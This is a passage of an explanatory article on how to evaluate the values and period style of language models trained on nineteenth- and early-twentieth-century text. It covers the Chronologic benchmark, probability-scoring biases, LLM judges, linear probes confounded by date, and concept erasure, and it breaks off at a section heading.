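Ted Underwood and six colleagues built *Chronologic* from 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each of its 866 questions specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The right answers nearly always come word for word from a text of the period. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, which may be taken from the same book or another historical source, or written by a modern person or a language model.

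There are 359 fill-in questions, which remove a phrase or sentence from a passage, and 273 generation questions, which ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 test knowledge and inference, including whether a model can recognise that nobody at the time could have known the answer.

Some questions depend on a point of view. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have seen it in 1922. Basu's own answer credits Indians, while a wrong answer from an 1882 colonial government report credits Macaulay. Both are in the formal prose of their time, so the choice between them depends largely on perspective. The other wrong answers come from twenty-first-century sources, so style alone could decide between them and Basu's answer.

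### Scores by probability

For models whose probabilities are accessible, the benchmark compares each answer's average log-probability per token. The table shows the percentage of times a right answer ranked first.

| Model | Fill-in | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie, conversational | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
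| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Each question has at most seven wrong answers, so random guessing would be right at least 12.5 per cent of the time. Both untuned Qwen models do worse than that on fill-in and generation questions. A model that merely lacked knowledge would score near chance, so something must be making these models favour wrong answers. *Chronologic* attributes this to style. The answers are long enough for style to determine their probability, and a modern model gives modern wording a higher probability than authentic period wording.

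The rest of the table fits this explanation. Qwen 72B has ten times as many parameters as Qwen 7B but scores only about two points higher on fill-in questions, so ability is not the main obstacle. On knowledge and inference questions, where answers can be as short as "Duke of Anjou", all the modern models score between 34 and 38 per cent.

Talkie could also lead its twin because it memorised some of the benchmark's source books. Underwood's team found no sign that four modern models had memorised the books, but did not check Talkie, whose training text may contain some of them. Memorisation is probably not the main reason for the lead, though, because the tuned Qwen, whose tuning text excluded those books, scores within about three points of Talkie on fill-in questions.

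The lead also looks smaller on the measure that *Chronologic* considers most meaningful, the Brier score. This is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. Talkie scores 0.157 and its twin 0.163.

### What fine-tuning taught Qwen

Qwen 7B's score on fill-in questions rose from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent after further training on 119 books from 1875 to 1924. The books contained 14.6 million tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of Talkie's training text. So little text is unlikely to have taught the model much about the nineteenth century, and its score on knowledge and inference questions fell slightly. Most of the gain therefore most likely came from learning the books' style.

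The books could also have taught the model which subjects writers raised, how they built an argument and what they treated as obvious, all of which help to predict a missing sentence. The training also included a small set of instructions, which may have made the format of the questions more familiar. Even 119 books contain plenty of opinions, and a model doesn't need many examples to learn that authors in 1890 often generalised about races. Some of the 27.6 points could therefore come from attitudes.

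Another run would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could tune a second copy of Qwen on the same books rewritten in modern English, so that it gets most of the facts and opinions without the period style. A score near 9 per cent would point to style, and a score near 36 per cent would point to content.

### Which wrong answers win

*Chronologic*'s best evidence on style is its analysis of errors. On 346 of the harder questions, wrong answers written by language models had a higher probability than the right answer 55 per cent of the time. The figure was 37 per cent for passages from other real sources and only 17 per cent for negations, which reverse the claim of the right answer but keep most of its wording.

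When right and wrong answers share a style, probability scoring seems to track content fairly well. However, some negations may be improbable because they are clumsy. In one passage about trade with Argentina, the original says that French trade will flourish wherever there are "women and luxury", and the negation says that it will wither wherever there are "scarcity and simplicity". The answers by language models may also score well for reasons other than style, because two modern models wrote many of them and a model tends to give high probability to the sort of thing that similar models write.

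Style also can't always be separated from content. *Chronologic* quotes an 1888 medical textbook, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", alongside a modern model's statement that the heart's contraction and relaxation are the "primary driver" of blood flow. Only "the real cause" implies that there is a single cause. The same could happen with moral language. Calling drink "the real cause" of poverty puts more of the blame on it than calling it "a key driver" does, though many readers would accept the two as paraphrases.

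### Scores for answers the model writes itself

The second scoring method has each model write its own answer, then scores style and substance separately. For style, Underwood's team trained two classifiers. One estimates when a passage was written, and the other distinguishes human passages of the period from imitations by language models. Both style scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the classifier can't distinguish a model's answers from genuine passages of similar date and length.

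For substance, versions of Claude compare each answer with reference answers. On 520 questions, an answer passes if it is at least as good as the right one. On the other 346, the judge compares it with every right and wrong answer, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a strength $\theta$ for each answer, much as chess ratings do:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

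The team then converted the strengths to a scale on which an average right answer scores 90. When six people compared 90 pairs of answers, they agreed with these ratings 69 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

| Model | Fill-in | Generation | Knowledge and inference | Date | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
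| Talkie, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, tuned on period answers | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

On fill-in questions, whether Talkie or Qwen 72B scores higher depends on the scoring method. When answers are scored by probability, the conversational Talkie gets 37.4 and Qwen gets 10.8, but when the models write their own answers, Qwen gets 19.1 and Talkie gets 6.3. Writing a suitable clause for the middle of a passage requires following instructions, which Talkie largely cannot do. Yakura and colleagues found a similar gap in their Talkie study, where the probability of a sentence under the base model was only weakly related to how well the sentence matched a model's verdict.

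Tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 questions with answers from period books improved its style but worsened its substance. Its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4, while its fill-in score fell from 65.6 to 38.9, even though some of the 340 examples were fill-in questions. An evaluator who took its convincing Victorian voice as a sign of reliable content would have been badly misled. The authenticity score also seems fairly easy to raise by tuning, and *Chronologic* advises against giving it much weight.

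The generation score did rise, from 44.0 to 53.8. That 9.8-point gain is just below the 11 points at which the benchmark treats a gap between models as statistically significant, and it means that a human reader would prefer the tuned model's answer about 55 per cent of the time. Style may also account for part of the rise, because the judge picks the answer that best fits the historical context, and *Chronologic* accepts that style is part of that fit. In the judge's comparisons, negations of the right answer, which assert the opposite of what the source said in something close to its own prose, beat the models' own answers 44 per cent of the time.

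But the judges respond to more than period style. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its date score fell by only 3 points, but its generation score fell by 14 points.

### When a classifier accepts what readers reject

Three of the same researchers had already found that an automated test of style can be easy to fool. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, they trained a classifier to estimate publication dates, then had several models continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare the estimated dates of the continuations with those of the real text.

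GPT-4o's divergence from the real text was 0.310 after a prompt with one example of period prose and 0.350 after a prompt with twenty, so more examples did not help. A version of GPT-4o-mini tuned on about 2,000 passages had a divergence of 0.002, lower than the 0.006 of GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

Human readers were harder to convince. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi and foreign places. Doctors of the time often blamed beriberi on a fungus, and writers often described foreign places in racial terms. Expert readers saw each real passage beside answers from three models and tried to pick the real one. They were right 56 per cent of the time and picked the tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 25 per cent for each.

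The two tests used different tuned models. Readers saw text from a model tuned on only about 200 passages, a tenth as many as were used for the model that fooled the classifier, so the difference between the results may not be entirely due to the judges. We also can't tell from the readers' choices whether they noticed a false attitude, a false fact or an odd phrase.

Judging attitudes directly was harder still. In an earlier round, three experts rated whether single answers were plausible for 1914, and their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.554, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be.

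### Writing the candidates in one style

The most direct remedy is to write all the candidate answers in the same style and change only the verdict. "It is right for a wife to earn wages" and "It is wrong for a wife to earn wages" have the same length and nearly the same words, so most of the effect of style cancels when their probabilities are compared. Negations have a low success rate in *Chronologic*, which suggests that this works reasonably well.

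Putting the answers in a common style doesn't remove every effect of wording. *Right* and *wrong* have different frequencies, and "It is wrong for" may be a more common opening than "It is right for", regardless of what follows. The style chosen can also affect the verdict, just as the register of a prompt can. And some opinions can't be expressed naturally in the other period's vocabulary, which limits the method to fairly simple statements.

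Another option is to list the answers in the prompt with letters and score only the letter. Style then no longer directly affects the probability of the scored text, though it can still influence which answer the model chooses. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared three test formats on 26 models of 2 billion parameters, and lettered options gave the least informative results. The format worked better with models of 7 billion parameters or more. Talkie is large enough in principle, but lettered questions must be rare in its training text.

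### Dividing by length

Scoring an answer by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used such sums to measure the values of eight models. They took 104 real requests, each with five ready-made answers labelled with the values that human raters associated with them. They scored each value by the average total log-probability of its answers, so a value with short answers would tend to rank high.

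The resulting value rankings correlated weakly with those from two questionnaires (averages of 0.31 and 0.28), although the questionnaire rankings correlated strongly with each other (0.74). Averaging per token changed some correlations but not this overall result.

*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that averaging replaces a bias towards short texts with one that depends on the tokenizer. Old spelling makes this bias worse because it produces extra tokens. The software that *Evalita-LLM* describes can divide by the number of bytes instead, as bits per byte does.

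Neither kind of division removes the effect of style. In the formula above, dividing by $n$ gives $c/n-s$, which has the same sign as $c-ns$, so two answers of equal length keep their order. *Chronologic* already averages per token, and modern models still score below chance.

### Subtracting the answer's own probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a correction that deals with wording more directly. They noticed that a model has to divide its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" came out ahead, because "U.S. of A." is a rare name for the country.

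Their solution is to measure how much the question raises the probability of an answer:

$$\text{score}(a)=\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(a\mid d)$$

Here $d$ is a short neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". Suppose an old-fashioned answer has a log-probability of −30 bits after the question and −36 after the lead-in alone, while a modern answer has −24 and −28. The modern answer has the higher raw probability, but the question raises the old-fashioned answer's log-probability by 6 bits and the modern one's by only 4, so the old-fashioned answer scores higher after the correction.

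The correction often helped. For the largest GPT-3 model, it gave the best or joint best result on 10 of 16 sets of questions. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 33.2 per cent with totals, 43.8 with averages and 58.0 with the correction. But on a test of choosing how a passage continues, accuracy was 77.2 per cent with averages and 53.5 with the correction.

Later studies found narrower benefits. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that the correction helps when the prompt does not list the options, but generally lowers accuracy for models that benefit from seeing them. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the correction separated small models from chance well but compared badly with other methods for larger models. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice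 Question Answering* (2026) tested both the correction and length normalisation on models that answer questions about images. Each helped when the right answer was short and hurt when it was long.

For period models, the correction works only if style lowers an answer's log probability by the same amount after the question as after the lead-in. That is unlikely, because the question has a style too. If its modern wording raised the modern answer's log probability by a further 3 bits, to −21, the modern answer would again have the higher corrected score, 7 bits to 6. The lead-in can also cause trouble, because "The answer is:" is common on web pages and exam papers, but a model trained on old books may predict poorly what follows it.

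More seriously, the correction can remove part of an attitude. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that it penalises answers that suit many questions. Suppose a period model makes "It is contrary to nature" a likely verdict on divorce, women's suffrage, cremation and much else. The evaluator may want to measure this tendency to condemn, but it also raises the answer's probability after the neutral lead-in, so the subtraction partly removes it.

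The choice of scoring method can change a study's conclusion. Qian and colleagues twice ranked six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. The first ranking used unnormalised scores for full answers. The second used lettered options, normalisation by character count and a different measure of success, and it largely reversed the first (a rank correlation of −0.6). Talkie and its twin also differ only in their training text, so an evaluator who compares their values by probability should report the result under several scoring rules. If the gap between the two models changes sign from one rule to another, it is not yet evidence that their values differ.

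## Do probes of a model's internal states find values or period style?

A probe needs no candidate answers, so it avoids the difficulty of wording them. It works on the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. But those numbers depend on the words on the page, so spelling, scanning errors and register can affect them too. Nobody seems to have published a probe of values in a period model, so the evidence on what such probes would find comes from other models and tasks.

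### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for approval, an evaluator collects texts about some practice and labels each one as approving or disapproving. The model processes each text, and the evaluator records its hidden state at one layer, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number in this list, $h$, by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

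$$P(\text{approves}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The language model stays unchanged. The evaluator then measures the probe's accuracy on texts outside the training set.

Such a probe detects the stance of a text's author, which the model may not share. To measure the model's own stance, the evaluator would have to apply the trained probe to a text that takes no side, such as "A married woman took a post as a clerk", and check whether the score shifts towards approval or disapproval. This test works only if the probe responds to approval rather than to something that accompanied approval in its training texts.

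A probe's high accuracy does not establish that it has found values rather than period style. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), which studies vision models, points out that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows an accurate linear probe. Probes also pick up properties correlated with the intended one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave weight to other features even in a setup designed to be as favourable as possible to learning only the target concept.

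### When the date gives the answer away

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 texts about caning schoolchildren, with these invented counts:

| | Approves | Disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the 1880s | 450 | 50 |
| Written in the 2010s | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only the date, and calls every old text approving, is right 900 times out of 1,000. By comparison, a probe that responds to stance might be right only 80 per cent of the time in both periods.

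| Test set | Date detector | Stance detector |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% | 80% |
| Equal numbers in all four groups | 50% | 80% |
| Mix reversed (old texts mostly disapprove) | 10% | 80% |

The date detector scores higher on an ordinary held-out test, which has the same mix as the training set. Training would therefore favour it, although a real probe would probably use both cues.

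He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for how much one label can reveal about another, which they use to study privacy in shared image data. It uses the AUROC, which here is the probability that a probe scores a random approving text above a random disapproving one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The best that date alone can do is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{date}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\bigl|P(\text{old}\mid\text{approves})-P(\text{old}\mid\text{disapproves})\bigr|$$

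In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9. A probe that scores above 0.9 must be using something besides the date. A lower score is inconclusive, because a probe that detects stance imperfectly may also score below 0.9. The evaluator should therefore calculate the AUROC separately within each period, where a probe that detects only the date scores 0.5.

### Bible translations with controlled overlap

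Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem in *Style or Content?*: classifiers meant to recognise a text's style could rely on its content instead. The Bible suits such an experiment because many translations give the same content in different styles.

They divided seven English translations into matching passages of five verses each. Five translations served for training and testing the classifiers, and the other two for a later check. The experimenters then controlled how many passages the translations had in common, using an overlap parameter:

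$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

$C$ is the passage and $S$ is the translation. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and $I(C;S)$, the mutual information, is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. With two equally common translations, $H(S)$ is 1 bit. If the translations supply entirely different passages, the passage is enough to identify the translation, so $I(C;S)$ is also 1 bit and $\alpha$ is 0. If they supply the same passages, knowing the passage doesn't help identify the translation, and $\alpha$ is 1. At $\alpha=0.4$, 40 per cent of the passages each translation supplies are shared, and the rest come from only one translation.

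Liu and colleagues trained classifiers at six levels of overlap and tested each one at all six. They started from RoBERTa-large, a modern language model, and adjusted all its weights. The table shows some of the results for two translations, the American Standard Version and Darby's, as percentages of correct answers.

| Overlap in training | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.4 | Tested at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
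| 0 | 94.9 | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained without overlap has the best score in the table when the test also has no overlap. Its accuracy drops to 55.3 per cent, barely better than guessing, when it can no longer identify the translation by its content. The classifier trained with full overlap stays between 86 and 89 per cent at every level of overlap.

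The first classifier probably learned the subject matter of the passages. It cannot simply have memorised which passage belonged to which translation, because the test passages were all new. Liu and colleagues assigned the exclusive passages in sequence, so one translation would have received the earlier books and the other the later ones. The classifier could then use names like Moses to identify the translation, even in an unfamiliar passage.

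With five translations, accuracy without overlap in training fell from 96.0 to 52.1 per cent. But guessing would give only 20 per cent, so this classifier must have learned a fair amount of style as well as content. A classifier can learn some of the intended property even when its training data contains a shortcut.

A second experiment tested how much content remained in the classifiers' internal states. The experimenters froze each trained classifier and took a layer of 256 numbers near its output. They trained a linear map for each of two translations, so that versions of the same passage would land close together. A retrieval counted as correct if a passage's nearest neighbour was its counterpart in the other translation. Retrieval succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time for classifiers trained without overlap, and less than 10 per cent of the time for those trained with full overlap.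 The pattern was the same for the two translations the classifiers had never seen.

The loss of content was gradual. All the classifiers began with high retrieval, inherited from RoBERTa. By the twentieth pass through the training data, retrieval was below 20 per cent with full overlap but still above 80 per cent with none.

This last result doesn't carry over directly to linear probes, which don't change the model's internal states. A well-designed stance probe can give readings that don't depend on the date, but information about the date stays in the model. The experimenters also left out translations with highly archaic language or distinctive spelling, though they kept the King James Version. An 1880s sermon differs much more obviously from a web page than the remaining translations differ from each other, so a stance probe would be more likely to rely on style than these results suggest.

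### Reversing the design

For a study of values, stance becomes the label and style becomes the shortcut. The overlap parameter is then

$$\alpha_{\text{stance}} = 1-\frac{I(\text{form};\text{stance})}{H(\text{stance})}$$

The parameter equals 1 when old and modern texts approve equally often. In the caning example, the date alone gives 90 per cent accuracy, even though the parameter is 0.47, which looks like a moderate imbalance. An evaluator should therefore report the counts along with the parameter.

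The simplest way to balance the example is to take 50 texts from each of the four groups. This leaves only 200 of the original 1,000, because dissenters are rare in both periods. Adding texts by Victorian opponents of caning would improve the probe more than adding texts by Victorian supporters. The groups also need to be balanced within each topic, or the probe may learn to associate caning with approval and divorce with disapproval.

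After training, the evaluator should vary the mix in the test set, as Liu and colleagues did. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses a similar procedure for directions in a model's internal states that represent concepts. During training, a text's setting strongly predicts its label. The test then weakens, removes or reverses that link while keeping the proportion of each label constant. Reversing the mix is the most revealing test because a date detector then scores below chance and can't be mistaken for a weak stance detector.

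Balancing old and modern texts does not remove other differences. If the Victorian opponents of caning wrote mostly pamphlets and the supporters mostly school reports, the probe can tell the two groups apart by genre, so genre has to be balanced in the same way.

### Random labels and shuffled labels

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, using little information from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using parts of speech. They gave each word a random tag from the 45 in use, so *run*, for example, might always be tagged as an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

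A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more complex probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones. Its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since it could have learned almost any set of tags. A linear probe also got 96.3 per cent of the real tags right on a version of ELMo whose layers for processing context had never been trained.

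*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, as a baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5 per cent of random tags right, which made it look unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

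A more serious problem for values is that a probe detecting a text's date instead of its values would easily pass this control. The date doesn't help predict labels assigned at random to words or texts, so the probe would score low on the control task and its selectivity would be high.

In a better control, the evaluator shuffles the real labels among the 500 old texts, and separately among the 500 modern ones. The old group still has 450 approving labels, so the date still predicts the label, but the labels now belong to random texts within each group. A probe trained on these labels can learn little beyond the date, so any advantage the real probe has over it comes from something other than the date.

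*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same with positions in a chain of reasoning, where later steps succeed less often. It shuffles labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their shuffled controls, with average AUROC advantages of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. If a stance probe had a similar advantage over controls shuffled within each period, that would be good evidence that it detects more than date, though it could still be detecting genre.

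### How far old spelling and scanning errors move internal states

Whether a probe trained on clean modern text will work on old text depends on how much the old form changes the hidden states. Boros and Ehrmann (2024), in *Investigating OCR-Sensitive Neurons to Improve Entity Recognition in Historical Documents*, measured this for scanning errors. They took 158,513 different nouns and verbs from corrected French newspapers and made three damaged versions of each, from light (*editor1al*) to severe (*eo1t0r1al*). They ran all the versions through two modern models and compared the activations in each of the 32 layers, using a similarity index that runs from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (the same pattern).

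In Llama 2, similarity fell to about 0.2 in some layers. In Mistral, it stayed between 0.97 and 1, perhaps because Mistral is better at French. A probe could therefore fail on damaged text in one model and work well in another. The probe's layer also matters. The first few layers and one near the middle hardly changed in either model, while many layers between them changed more.

These were single words with simulated errors. In a real sentence, a model can use the context to work out what *editor1al* means, so the figures for Llama 2 probably overstate the problem for whole texts.

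Manjavacas and Fonteyn provide some evidence about old spelling from real sentences. They tested whether hidden states capture the sense in which a writer uses a word, such as *crossed* in a passage that begins "They must haue houses warme, as your Pigions haue". For each sense of 191 words, they averaged the hidden states from example quotations in the Oxford English Dictionary, then assigned new quotations to the sense with the nearest average. Their historical model, MacBERTh, did best regardless of the number of examples per sense. Two examples per sense were enough for it to beat always choosing the most common sense.

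The modern and historical models converged for nouns, verbs and adjectives in eighteenth-century texts. In texts from then on, old spelling seems to have little effect on how well a modern model captures a word's meaning. Scanning errors and register are probably larger problems than spelling in English texts from the period covered by Talkie and most of TypewriterLM's corpus.

Old words can cause more trouble than old spellings. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling* (2019), a BERT-based part-of-speech tagger mislabeled the pronoun *thee* in 216 of 272 cases in early modern English, but generally handled an extra *e* at the end of a word correctly. *Thee* survived in prayers and hymns long after it left ordinary prose, so a probe could easily treat it as a sign of religious opinion.

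Levchenko found that old and modern Italian sentences have similar embeddings, but this is only slightly reassuring. Even a small shift in the hidden state can change a probe's output if it is along the direction the probe uses.

If one type of respelling always moves a model's hidden state the same distance in the same direction, an evaluator can estimate that movement and subtract it. *Examining Language Modeling Assumptions Using an Annotated Literary Dialect Corpus* (2024) describes a way to test this, using 3,871 non-standard spellings from literature. It puts the standard word and its variants into the same sentence and records how far and in which direction each variant moves the hidden state. The variants include simulated scanning errors, such as *cikcos* for *circus*. Subtraction is more likely to work for spelling than for scanning errors, which Manjavacas and Fonteyn describe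 as nearly random.

### Training on one form and testing on another

An evaluator can train a stance probe only on modern texts and test it on old ones, then do the reverse. The probe can't learn the broad contrast between old and modern language in training, because all its training texts have the same form. If it still ranks texts from the other period correctly by stance, it has learned something that both forms share. That could be a difference in genre, if supporters wrote reports and opponents wrote pamphlets in both periods.

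A probe can fail to transfer even when the model still represents what the probe was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes often failed on a different kind of task, but new probes trained on that task did well. The hidden states still contained the information, but encoded it differently. So when a stance probe trained on one language form fails on another, the evaluator should train a new probe on the second form before concluding that the model does not represent stance there.

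Accuracy can also collapse simply because old spelling shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose approving modern texts score +1 on the probe and disapproving ones −1, and old spelling adds 2 to a text's score. Approving old texts then score +3 and disapproving ones +1. The probe classifies all the old texts as approving, so its accuracy on a balanced set of them falls to 50 per cent. It still ranks every approving text above every disapproving one, so its AUROC remains at 1. Evaluators should therefore report both measures.

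The same shift could produce a false finding about values. An evaluator who compared average scores would conclude that the old texts were 2 points more approving, even though spelling caused the entire difference. This error can occur even if the probe has an excellent AUROC in each period, because AUROC depends only on the order of scores within that period.

Training on both forms together reduces the risk. *Standardizing linguistic data* (2020) swapped old and new spellings in otherwise identical sentences to test software that finds the dictionary form of French words. Spelling made very little difference to the software's accuracy, as long as its training data included both spellings.

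### A second probe for date or scan quality

An evaluator can train another probe on the same hidden states to predict each text's date or OCR error rate. If the date probe does well, the stance probe could be using the date as a shortcut, but it may not be. The evaluator can then check whether the two probes' scores correlate among texts with the same stance. A strong correlation would suggest that the stance probe responds to date.

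Poor accuracy at predicting a text's date is reassuring only if the probe could have detected the date. Manjavacas and Fonteyn first tried to date sentences with a regression on fixed sentence embeddings, but the results were uninformative. They then trained the models themselves to judge which of two sentences was later, and the resulting estimates were clearly better than guessing. A linear probe on a single sentence may therefore miss clues to the date that the model can learn to use.

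*Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) contains a useful example of checking a probe in advance. It comes closest to a probe of period models because it uses ChronoGPT, a family of models whose training text ends at different dates, but it tests for leaked facts rather than values. The test was whether probes could predict a person's year of death from an old Wikipedia biography written while that person was still alive.

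In a pilot, the researchers put the year of death at the start of the text to test whether the probe could find it. When they averaged the hidden states of the last 16 tokens of a 128-token passage, the probe did no better than it did without the year, so they switched to the first 16 tokens. Without this check, a failure to find leaked dates would have been little evidence that there were none. An evaluator of values could run a similar check by adding a sentence of clear approval or disapproval and seeing whether the probe's score moves in the expected direction.

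The necessary models can be downloaded, and Luo and colleagues list where to find Talkie, TypewriterLM, and two smaller period models, GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox. Each model needs its own probe, because the numbers in one model's hidden states don't correspond in any fixed way to those in another's.

### Erasing the date

Researchers can also try to remove the date from the hidden states and see whether the stance probe still works. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a label exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the label. It then finds the smallest change that makes these averages equal:

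$$r(h)=h-W^{+}P\,W\,(h-\bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the overall average. $W$ rescales the hidden states so that their directions are uncorrelated and equally variable, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the date, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, and it holds exactly only on the data used to calculate the change.

The main objection to erasure is that it also removes real information about values when values are correlated with date. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of software that screens job applications. Removing gender from the hidden states can make it harder to predict a person's profession, because many professions are strongly associated with one gender.

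The caning example shows how large the damage can be. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for date (+1 for old, −1 for modern) and one for stance (+1 for approval, −1 for disapproval). The average stance is 0.8 for old texts and −0.8 for modern ones. To make the averages equal, LEACE sets the date number to zero and subtracts 0.8 times the original date number from the stance number.

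| Texts | Number | Stance before | Stance after LEACE | Stance after erasure within each stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, approving | 450 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Old, disapproving | 50 | −1 | −1.8 | −1 |
| Modern, approving | 50 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Modern, disapproving | 450 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |

Before LEACE, a typical old text (approving) and a typical modern one (disapproving) are 2 points apart. Afterwards they are 0.4 points apart, a gap that noise would often hide in a real model. LEACE also reduces the average difference between the periods to exactly zero, although in this example that difference came entirely from real differences in opinion. Because LEACE makes the averages equal by design, it can't show whether two periods differ in their average attitudes.

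LEACE still doesn't hide the date completely. After erasure, old approving texts score 0.2 and modern approving texts score 1.8. He and colleagues prove that when two properties are correlated, linear erasure of one must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased property detectable among items that match on the other.

Holstege and colleagues offer a variant, SPLICE, that preserves the correlation between the hidden states and the property of interest, which can help when the evaluator keeps an existing probe. But they prove that if the evaluator trains a new linear probe after erasure, without the usual penalty on large weights, it will make the same predictions under SPLICE as under LEACE.

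Instead, He and colleagues propose erasing differences only between items with the same value of the property of interest. In the caning example, this would remove what distinguishes old from modern texts among those that approve, and separately among those that disapprove. This leaves stance intact, as the last column of the table shows. They tested the method on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where the two properties were linked nearly as strongly as in the caning example. Linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost under LEACE.

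Nobody seems to have tried this on period text. It requires reliable stance labels and enough dissenting texts from each period to estimate the differences. If Victorian supporters of caning approved of it more strongly than modern supporters do, the method would also remove that difference along with the style.

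## What can go wrong when the model is simply asked for its opinion?

Asking the model outright is less simple than it looks, because the model may interpret the question differently from how the evaluator meant it. Even when the model writes that something is wicked or commendable, someone still has to sort the replies into approval, disapproval or neither.

Yakura and colleagues wanted to know how contact with Talkie changes people's view of the past, so they needed clear moral verdicts from Talkie and from GPT-5.5, their modern comparison. They described in unusual detail how they tried to get these verdicts, including which attempts failed.

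### From poll question to unfinished sentence

They started with about 420 questions from old Gallup polls and earlier research on perceived moral decline, then added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. They turned suitable questions into stems, which are sentences that stop just before the verdict. The table shows five of their six criteria.

| Criterion | Example |
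|---|---|
| A model from before 1930 can answer it | A 1954 question about a Supreme Court ruling became one about teaching children of different races in the same schools |
| It asks for a moral evaluation | A question on whether smoking causes lung cancer fails, because it asks about a fact |
| The stem contains no moral vocabulary | A 1969 poll asked whether premarital relations are wrong, but the stem names only the act |
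| Readers in 1930 and today would both understand it | "The birth control movement" became married couples limiting the number of their children |
| Talkie completes it with an evaluation | Stems about the amount a government spends fail, because Talkie answers with a size |

Finally, the study's ethics approval had to cover the question. Forty-one questions passed, and the researchers chose twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

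This selection favours disagreement between old and new. Yakura and colleagues ranked General Social Survey questions by how much public agreement had changed between the earliest and latest surveys, and kept the one with the largest change in each subject area. That makes sense for an experiment on changing morals, but it means the twelve questions can't show how often a period model and a modern one disagree in general.

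### Questions that Talkie misread

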